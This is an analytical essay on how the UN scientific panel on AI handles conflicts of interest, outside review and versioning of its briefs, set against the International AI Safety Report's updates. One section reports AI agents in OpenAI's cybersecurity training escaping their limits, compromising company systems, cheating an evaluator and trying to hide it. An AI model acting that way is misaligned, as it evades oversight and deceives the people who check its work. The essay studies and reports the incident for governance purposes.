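Research grants may matter more than any of these jobs. Most members are computer scientists, and Oweke writes that industry heavily funds AI research. Anyone can look up who works for Google, but a short biography rarely mentions that a company pays for half of a professor's doctoral students.

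Outside ties are almost unavoidable on an unpaid panel, where employers in effect donate part of members' time. Paying members would slightly reduce their dependence on outside funding, though few professors would give up their grants for a UN fee for part-time work.

### Whether industry experts should take part

The best reason to include people from industry is that they know things other experts don't. An engineer who has run AI agents for thousands of customers can tell the group which failures are common and which would surprise the people who built the system. Such an engineer may also recognize exaggerated claims in a rival's marketing faster than a professor would. The ozone treaty's technology panel relies on this kind of knowledge when it judges whether a substitute chemical works in a real refrigerator.

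A less convincing argument for including industry members is that they bring access to information. Employees usually owe their company confidentiality, so they can't share the most interesting facts. If they did, the panel would have a finding whose evidence readers could not inspect. The panel would do better to send the company a written request and publish the answer, which wouldn't require anyone from the company to be a member.

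One argument against inclusion is that funding affects findings, for which there is good evidence, most of it from medicine. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, found that studies sponsored by drug and device makers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The usual checks on a study's design did not explain the difference. A working group that grades only the methods of a company's study may therefore miss some of the effect of funding, which is a reason to record the funder as well.

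The evidence on AI is thinner. Oweke argues that industry money skews research towards commercial uses and away from effects on society, and adds that employees have accused some big technology firms of suppressing unfavourable research. If so, part of the bias comes from which studies are done and published. Excluding four members would not supply the missing studies, so the panel would still be reading much the same evidence, including the developers' own test results.

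Medical sponsorship is also an imperfect comparison, because panel members review other people's research in front of 39 colleagues. A member who defended an employer too eagerly would have to persuade experts with no stake in the company and some who work for its competitors. But those colleagues can allow for a member's interest only if they know about it.

In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a compromise in which the main expert committee would have no members with direct ties to industry or government. Industry would have an advisory council, and each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties. Three experts would make up 15% to 20% of a group of 15 to 20, a larger share than the four American company employees make up on the UN panel. But the experts with industry ties would advise and draft below the committee, which would write the annual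 report.

This arrangement seems better than either a ban or full membership. The UN can't adopt it in full before 2029, because the Assembly has already appointed members with industry ties to the only committee. The panel can get close to it by limiting those members' role whenever a brief concerns their employer's business.

### The five proposals by Tucker and colleagues

Tucker and colleagues made five proposals in July, which go well beyond conflicts of interest:

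1. Publish the method for assessing evidence, choosing priorities and reaching conclusions when members disagree.
2. Publish more of the process, including meeting summaries, records of deliberation, evidence submissions and replies to outside experts.
3. Set out competing scientific views, using calibrated language.
4. Publish every member's interests and all funding, and create a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal and attention to balance in author teams.
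5. Pool or ring-fence the panel's money, and separate its scientific work from its secretariat.

They treat the first three as within the panel's powers and leave the last two to governments and the UN Secretariat. That seems too generous to the panel on members' interests. The resolution does not stop the 40 members from publishing their declarations this month, and they could adopt recusal rules at an online meeting.

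The proposal to publish records of deliberation is the most doubtful. Members may be less willing to change their minds if a government or an employer can read who said what. A list of decisions, recusals and unresolved objections would give readers most of what they need.

The authors also disclosed their own interests in two sentences. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and their laboratory receives grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. The disclosure helps readers weigh the criticism, since someone who recommended the panel has little obvious reason to want it to fail.

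The IPCC's practice of keeping disclosures confidential has some merit. People may be willing to tell a committee, but not the public, about a relative's job or the size of their savings, and a scientist working in a hostile political climate may have good reason to keep a funder's name private. The UN panel could split its form into a public part and a confidential part. The public part would name each employer, each funder and each company in which the member has a significant investment, with a broad range for the amount. Only the reviewers would see relatives' names and exact sums.

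If each conflict-of-interest form takes half an hour to complete and 15 minutes to review, a panel of 40 needs only 30 hours of work in total.

The IPCC relies largely on its elected officers to review conflict-of-interest forms, but the UN panel has only two such officers, co-chairs Bengio and Ressa. Both have posts to declare, as Bengio is co-president of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, and Ressa co-founded Rappler. Each would have to decide alone on the other's form. A better committee would consist of an ethics lawyer, a scientist nominated by an academy and one ordinary member of the panel. The two outsiders would hold a majority even in a case involving a co-chair.

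### The Byline Times investigation

In the Ahmed investigation, published on 25 September 2026, Byline Times made the more serious allegation that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it had assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest (the quotation marks are Byline Times's).

The panel's list of donors does not show that any member stood to gain from a finding or that any donor changed one. Tucker and colleagues, who in July had criticised the lack of detail about funding and interests, wrote that it was "not evidence of capture".

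Under the IPCC's definition, a tie between a member and a donor is a conflict of interest only if three conditions hold. The member must have a current interest in the relationship, such as a salary or grant. The donor must care how the panel assesses a particular company, for instance because it still owns shares in that company. And the panel's work must be able to affect the company or the member's funding. A reviewer can check all three conditions, but a headline about the tie is not enough to determine whether they hold.

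Readers also cannot learn from an acknowledgement of conflicts what the UN did about them. The members concerned might have stepped out of the relevant drafting, or the reviewers might have judged the interests too small to matter. In its *FAQ*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relies on disclosure and on members serving in their personal capacity to keep its advice impartial. This general assurance does not include the outcome of any individual case.

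The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report, however competent the panel that wrote it. The partnership, a network of science academies, has some experience of this problem because it runs its own expert studies. If the UN panel had published declarations of interest in March, it could have answered many questions about conflicts in September by pointing to a dated page. Publishing them now would still help, though some readers would assume the newspaper had forced the panel to do it.

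### Worked example: four members and one brief

Suppose a working group is preparing a brief on how well developers' safeguards stop AI agents from breaking into other organisations' systems. One large developer supplies much of the evidence. Four members of the group have a connection to it:

- an engineer who works for the developer and owns $200,000 of its shares
- a professor who gets a third of their laboratory's money from the developer
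- the head of an AI safety charity that receives half its budget from one of the developer's main investors
- an official whose ministry writes the rules for AI agents in one country and is considering buying the developer's products

For each declared interest, the reviewers ask whether it is current and whether the brief could help or harm the person who declared it, or an organisation they depend on. If it could, the reviewers ask whether stepping out of part of the work would be enough.

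| Member | How the brief could affect them | Decision | What the panel publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Through the job and the shares | Limited role: answers written questions, but does not draft, grade or approve | Employer, shareholding and limited role |
| Professor | The developer might end the grant | Drafts, but leaves passages on the developer and does not grade its evidence | Funder, range of the amount and recusal |
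| Charity head | Alarm might attract donations; harm to the developer might upset the main donor | Drafts with a co-author who has no such tie; leaves passages on the developer and on funding for safety research | Donor, its share of the budget, its investment and recusal |
| Official | The brief might criticise the ministry's rules or the product it wants to buy | Drafts, but leaves passages on those rules and that product | Post, duties and recusal |

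Selling the shares would not make the engineer eligible to write the brief. If the brief moved the share price by 1%, the engineer would gain or lose $2,000, but the engineer's salary and the goodwill of a manager who decides on promotions are probably each worth far more. The engineer would also have a conflict if the brief concerned only a rival, because criticism of the rival could help the engineer's employer.

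An employee of a company that sells AI for almost everything could have a conflict of interest on nearly every subject. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Google and Meta compete with it, so the employers of three panel members had some stake in how the September brief described OpenAI's agents. The panel would have to set a limit, and a reasonable one is to keep employees from working on passages about their employer, its main competitors and the companies it has invested in. They could still work on subjects such as how AI affects scientific research, provided the text does not compare products.

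How to handle the professor's conflict depends on the terms of the funding. If the developer had paid for one workshop, publishing the declaration would be enough. If the grant contract let the developer block papers it disliked, the professor should have the same limited role as the engineer, whatever the size of the grant.

The charity head is the hardest case because people tend to object to the head's views rather than the charity's funding. Suppose the head has said on television that AI agents are dangerous. The group can balance that known view with a member who thinks the danger is exaggerated. The funding creates two opposing interests. An alarming brief might help the charity raise money, but a brief that damaged the developer might lose the charity its largest donor. Readers can't assume that these interests cancel out, because they can't tell which is stronger, and the stronger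 one may change when the grant comes up for renewal.

When a government official works on a brief, a promise not to accept instructions helps, but a good official often knows what the minister wants without being told. The IPCC also asks people who prepare a report to avoid approving it on a government's behalf. The UN panel's reports don't need government approval, but the official could still end up negotiating over the brief at the Global Dialogue, so someone else from the ministry should do that.

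The group might argue that only the engineer understands the developer's logs, and ask for an exception like the one the IPCC allows. The panel should be slow to agree, because at least one of the many applicants it turned down can probably read the logs. If nobody can, the engineer could draft the technical description, an outsider could check it, and the panel could publish the reason for the exception.

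Recusal has to cover reading drafts as well as writing them. The UN panel lets members read every group's drafts, so the engineer would learn of findings about their employer several weeks in advance. The company could use that time to prepare a response, or the engineer could sell the shares. The IPCC's definition of a conflict of interest is meant partly to prevent this kind of advantage, even if the engineer never changes the draft.

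Recusals should also lower the number of replies needed for the full panel to approve a brief. Under the written procedure suggested earlier, 27 of the 40 members must reply that they have read it. If these four people all recused themselves from the final decision, 36 members would remain, and the two-thirds rule should require 24 replies. If the panel still required 27, every recusal would make a brief harder to approve, and busy co-chairs would have a reason to discourage members from declaring a conflict.

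## Publishing between annual reports: two worked cases

Once the members approve a text, it has to reach officials while it is still accurate. Both AI assessments have tried to publish between their main reports. The International AI Safety Report issued two Key Updates in late 2025, and the UN panel issued its first thematic brief in September 2026. Bengio helps lead both projects, but the two groups prepared their texts quite differently.

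### The Key Updates of late 2025

By October 2025, nine months after the first full edition, Bengio had concluded that AI was moving too fast for "a single yearly publication". Significant changes could happen within months, sometimes weeks.

In the October update, Bengio and colleagues gave good evidence that an annual report can go out of date before the next one appears. Models released in early 2024 answered less than 5% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 subjects. By August 2025 the best models answered about 26%. On a test of real software problems, the best score rose from about 40% in late 2024 to over 60%. An official still relying on the January edition that autumn would probably have underestimated both abilities.

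The release dates below come from PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The other details come from the October update and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

| | October update | November update |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 15 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 |
| Subject | New abilities of AI systems, and what they mean for biological risk, cyber security, jobs and human oversight | Technical safeguards, and how companies and governments manage risk |
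| Writers | 18 | 13, of whom 11 had worked on the October update |
| Secretariat staff | 14 | 13 |
| Outside specialists thanked for comments or support | 5 | 3 |

Bengio described the updates as "shorter, focused reports". The writers kept the November update short partly by leaving out measures that help society withstand harm from AI, and told readers that the 2026 edition would cover them. More briefs should include a notice like this, so that readers know the writers haven't forgotten the subject.

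The schedule was less convincing than the argument for it. No update appeared for more than eight months after the January edition. Two then came out 41 days apart, and the next full edition followed 70 days after the second. If the field can change within weeks, the project needed an update in the spring or summer of 2025. The schedule has probably not improved since. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a web page last revised on 1 June 2026, still lists only two updates.

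No single event prompted either update. The October update covers areas where "especially significant changes" had occurred since January. For example, AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, between 76 and 106 days before the update came out. The November update charts attacks on AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released 57 days earlier.

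The project relied mainly on people already involved in it for review. Its advisory panel gave technical feedback, and the updates list 23 senior advisers. The Australian page lists four Australian organisations as contributors from civil society and industry. None of them appears in the November update's list of contributors, so the review may have been wider than that list suggests.

Bengio, the chair, had the final say on both updates, as he did on the 2024 interim edition. Slightly oddly, both also carry a disclaimer about his views. According to the October disclaimer, the text does not represent them, and according to the November one, it does not necessarily represent them. This is presumably because the updates summarize research rather than give opinions, though someone still has to take responsibility for the summary.

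The publication details of each update include a series number and an email address for enquiries, but do not explain how the project corrects mistakes. There is at least one to correct. The caption of the chart of attacks says the models came out between April 2024 and July 2025, but two of the named models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. The error is small, but a reader who trusts the caption will think the evidence is two months older than it is.

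### What the February 2026 edition kept and changed

The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The edition had the same chair and lead writers as the updates, and the updates' advisers also formed its advisory panel. The November update came out just before the new edition's evidence cut-off, so the writers probably prepared much of the two texts together.

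Bengio and colleagues narrowed the new edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argued that careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the UN panel.

Some findings changed between the updates and the full edition in ways that readers could easily misunderstand. The October update reported that the length of tasks AI systems could complete half the time had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. The full edition in February gave a figure of about half an hour, because it counted only tasks that systems completed reliably. An official who had put "two hours" in a speech needed a note explaining the difference.

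The finding on jobs also changed. The highlights of the October update mention only that overall figures for jobs and wages had moved little. In February the writers added signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations. The two summaries don't show whether new studies had appeared or the writers had more space.

### The UN panel's brief on the OpenAI incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the limits set for them and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, without a person directing each step.

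| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | First company disclosure | 0 |
| August | METR's report on its investigation | – |
| 26 August | Further company disclosure | 36 |
| 21 September | The UN panel releases its brief | 62 |
| 23 September | The Security Council meets on AI and international security, with Bengio attending | 64 |

The panel released the brief at a good time to attract attention, as world leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly's high-level week. It also offered journalists interviews with selected members. But this timing left only 26 days after the August disclosure, and the panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version". A six-week schedule starting on 26 August would have ended on 7 October, too late for both meetings. However, the panel could have started work in July, and a ten-day outside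 review would have fitted into those 26 days.

The brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws mainly on disclosures by both companies, METR's independent investigation and wider research, according to its web page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief also draws on an article by two of the panel's members.

The companies had the best information and the strongest reasons to present it favourably, so METR's investigation was essential. The panel still could not compel OpenAI to disclose anything it had left out. Using the members' article is reasonable, since people who have studied an incident closely are useful authors. But they may find it hard to abandon an interpretation they have already published. The usual remedy is a co-author or reviewer who reads the evidence differently.

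The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not name the brief's authors or any outside reviewers in its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). It does say that the secretariat did not direct the scientific work.

In the brief, loss of control means that people can no longer dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. The brief separates what happened in 2026 from what might happen with more capable agents, and does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might occur. It also notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It makes no recommendations, but reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt.

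The publicity was less restrained than the brief. On its web page the panel calls the incident a warning of "one possible route" to loss of control, and in the press release it says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident, at a company that had overlooked basic security, is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Most journalists will read only the press release, so a reviewer should check it against the brief.

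### The case against the brief

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) published *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* 15 days after the release. They object to the panel's choice of incident, how it framed the incident, the solutions it discussed and its own opacity. The panel's answers below all predate the article, so none is a direct reply.

The critics ask why the panel took up this incident first and why it treated agents as a special category. They see the incident as a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct that happened to involve an agent.

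The panel justifies its choice by saying that the incident was among the clearest real-world warnings so far. That is a good reason to write about it, but it doesn't explain why the subject came before child safety or the environment. The February edition of the Safety Report had concentrated on frontier risks partly to complement the UN panel, but the panel then devoted its first brief to a frontier risk too. A third Key Update, which Bengio was in a good position to arrange, could have covered the incident and left the panel free to start with another subject.

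According to Tucker and colleagues, the system "did exactly what it was built to do". If developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforce any norms, harmful shortcuts become the logical choice. Describing the result as the agents' behaviour shifts blame away from the company.

They also object to the brief's language. The brief says that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour that follows from corporate choices, and do not imply humanlike minds. Yet it also compares the agents' written reasoning to "motivated reasoning" in humans, and says that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit the group.

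The critics are right about the language. "Willingly" describes a motive, and a disclaimer does not help an official who receives only that paragraph by email. A good editor could have fixed this in an afternoon, and missing such fixes is one drawback of publishing an unedited version.

Their broader argument is less persuasive. If a fixed goal and weak norms predictably lead agents to take harmful shortcuts, that is close to what the panel means by misalignment. In its press release, the panel also acknowledged the company's failings, calling neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" before turning to the graver possibility that training leads agents to adopt goals of their own. Lu, a panel member who works on AI engineering, wanted safeguards to cover "both the AI itself and the system around it".

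The two sides mainly disagree about whether good security and legal liability will also contain much more capable agents. If they will, the critics' account is sufficient and talk of agents' goals is a distraction. But ordinary security will not be enough if agents learn to understand safeguards and plan around them. The incident somewhat supports the panel, because the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. It can't settle the question, though, since nobody knows whether the same agents would have escaped a properly secured test.

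In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) had made a related complaint about the July report but praised one bullet point, where the panel wrote that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions". The bullet point also mentions targeting and amplification, so its subject is somewhat different, but a similar sentence near the start of the September brief would have answered part of the criticism.

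Tucker and colleagues think the panel favours technical solutions over making companies pay for harm. The brief does discuss civil liability, which it calls an established way to place some costs on those responsible. It then lists difficulties, including proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one firm to cover. It also discusses insurers, who could give companies a reason to prevent harm.

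A company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, so liability deters the largest harms least. But the critics make a good practical point that governments can act on corporate misconduct without first deciding whether AI might cause human extinction. According to the brief, some experts find extinction plausible, others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists. That is a fair way to record a dispute among researchers, but it doesn't show how opinion is divided on the panel.

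The fourth complaint is about the panel's "structural opacity". Several of the same researchers had raised the subject in July. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the panel had left open how it secures and demonstrates its independence. Ahmed's Byline Times investigation had also appeared by October.

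The panel usually answers that its findings need no UN approval and that its members serve in a personal capacity. This addresses concerns about UN pressure, but outsiders still don't know who drafted the brief or who agreed to its release. The panel could publish both facts in two sentences.

### The two cases compared

| | Key Updates | UN panel's brief |
|---|---|---|
| Days from trigger to release | No single trigger; 76–106 days after the mathematics result (October), 57 after the newest model identified above (November) | 62 after the first company disclosure, 26 after the August one |
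| Evidence base | Published research, test results and developers' reports | Company disclosures, METR's investigation, wider research and an article by two members |
| Outside review | National advisers, senior advisers and a few named specialists | None mentioned in the announcement |
| Who approved | The chair | Not stated; the announcement presents the findings as the panel's |
| How corrections are made | No stated procedure; readers can write to the secretariat | New versions at the same web address, with earlier ones listed below |

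The 40-member panel was about as quick as a project led by one person. The measures are rough, because an incident has a clearer starting date than a general trend, but they suggest that consulting 40 people doesn't have to cause much delay.

The Safety Report handled review better, while the UN panel planned better for corrections. Each could adopt the other's approach within weeks, because the panel already has access to outside specialists and the Safety Report needs only a web page that lists changes.

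### Version numbers and expiry dates

The panel promised to post updated versions of the brief on the same page and keep the old ones available. On 30 September that page listed only the 21 September version, and the critics were still linking to "Version 1" on 6 October.

Keeping old versions matters because people will have quoted them. If a minister cites a finding in October and the panel changes it in December, a journalist should be able to see that the minister quoted it correctly. The panel also needs to settle on one title for the brief, since the web page currently gives two slightly different ones.

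A numbering rule would help readers judge whether a new version matters to them. The panel could call the first release 1.0 and use 1.1 for corrections that leave every finding unchanged. The co-chairs could approve these corrections. A version that changes a finding would be numbered 2.0 and require the agreement of the full panel. Each new version should open with a list of changes, so that an official who has read 1.0 doesn't have to reread the whole brief.

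Readers learn little from the word "unedited" about how far to trust the findings, and people tend to drop such labels. When the panel published its preliminary report in July, the head of its secretariat, Gill, described what the report recorded as "independently verified, and impossible to set aside", according to the United Nations, although the panel had named no outside reviewers. If the head of the secretariat can overlook the word "preliminary", busy diplomats will too. A sentence such as "No outside expert has reviewed this version" would be harder to ignore.

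An **expiry date** is the day after which readers should stop relying on a finding unless the panel has renewed it. For a figure that doubles every *d* months, the panel can decide what error it will tolerate and calculate the date. If it accepts a figure that is too low by a factor of *k*, the figure expires after

*T* = *d* × log₂(*k*)

If the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every 4.6 months, a published figure will be half the current value after 4.6 months and too low by a factor of 1.5 after about 2.7 months. Counting from its release, the October update's figure of "over two hours" would have become outdated in early January 2026 if the panel tolerates a factor of only 1.5, or in early March if it tolerates a factor of 2. The next full edition came out between those dates. METR estimated about 14.5 hours for a new model in February, so even the January date may have been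 too late.

Different parts of a brief need different expiry dates. The account of what happened at OpenAI between May and July does not expire, though the panel may have to correct it. Statements about what current agents can do might last three months. Findings about safeguards could last six months, unless a developer or evaluator reports an incident that contradicts them.

### Carrying a brief into the next annual report

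The second Global Dialogue, where the panel must present its findings, opens 224 days after the brief's release. If agents' tasks keep doubling in length every 4.6 months, they will be about three times as long by then, so the drafters can't simply copy the brief's findings into the annual report.

Governments will start using the brief before May. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Dialogue's new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. These will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Until the annual report appears, diplomats will have only the July report and the briefs to work from. Some will have based a position on a September finding, and they will need to know if the panel has changed its mind.

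The annual report should therefore contain a short table that lists each finding from the year's briefs and gives it one of four labels: confirmed, changed, withdrawn or overtaken by events. An entry might read:

> The September brief (version 1.0) reported that AI agents in one company's tests pursued goals that conflicted with human intentions. This finding has **changed** and no longer rests on one company, because a second developer has reported similar incidents. Chapter 4 gives the evidence.

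The example is hypothetical, but the critics already point to Anthropic's account of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models. The group drafting the chapter would have to decide how similar the cases are.

Drafters should also cite the original evidence rather than their own earlier brief. The November Key Update reports that three developers could not rule out that their new models might help people build biological weapons, and it cites the October update for this. The evidence was the developers' own internal testing. Elsewhere, the November update marks references to company documents with an asterisk, but the October update is not a company document, so the reference to it has none. Readers scanning for asterisks would therefore miss that the claim rests on company evidence.

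The same problem could affect the UN panel on a larger scale. If the annual report cites the September brief, and the brief draws on an article by two members, a reader may count the same argument three times.

### A checklist for a brief between annual reports

1. **Trigger.** Give the date of the event or new evidence, and explain in a sentence or two why this subject came before the others on the panel's list.
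2. **Sources.** Mark evidence from companies with a stake in the findings, and any work by the panel's own members.
3. **People.** Name the authors and outside reviewers. Include at least one reviewer who disputes the framing. For the September brief, a lawyer who specialises in corporate liability would have been a good choice.
4. **Approval.** State who approved this version and when.
5. **Language.** Before release, replace words that attribute motives to AI systems with descriptions of what the systems did.
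6. **Press release.** Check that no sentence in it is stronger than the brief.
7. **Lead time.** Publish at least five working days before the meeting the brief is meant to inform. Xinhua dates the release of the second brief, on AI capacity, to the day before the Bridgetown summit, and UNIN has an entry for it dated two days earlier. Either way, delegates had little time to read it.
8. **Version.** Put the version number and date on every page, keep one title and one web address, list all changes, and leave old versions online.
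9. **Expiry.** Give each finding that depends on current AI systems a date after which readers should not rely on it. Name the person who will review it before then.
10. **Annual report.** Assign each finding to a working group, which must go back to the original sources and label the finding confirmed, changed, withdrawn or overtaken. If the group can no longer find evidence for it, the panel should withdraw the finding in the brief as well.
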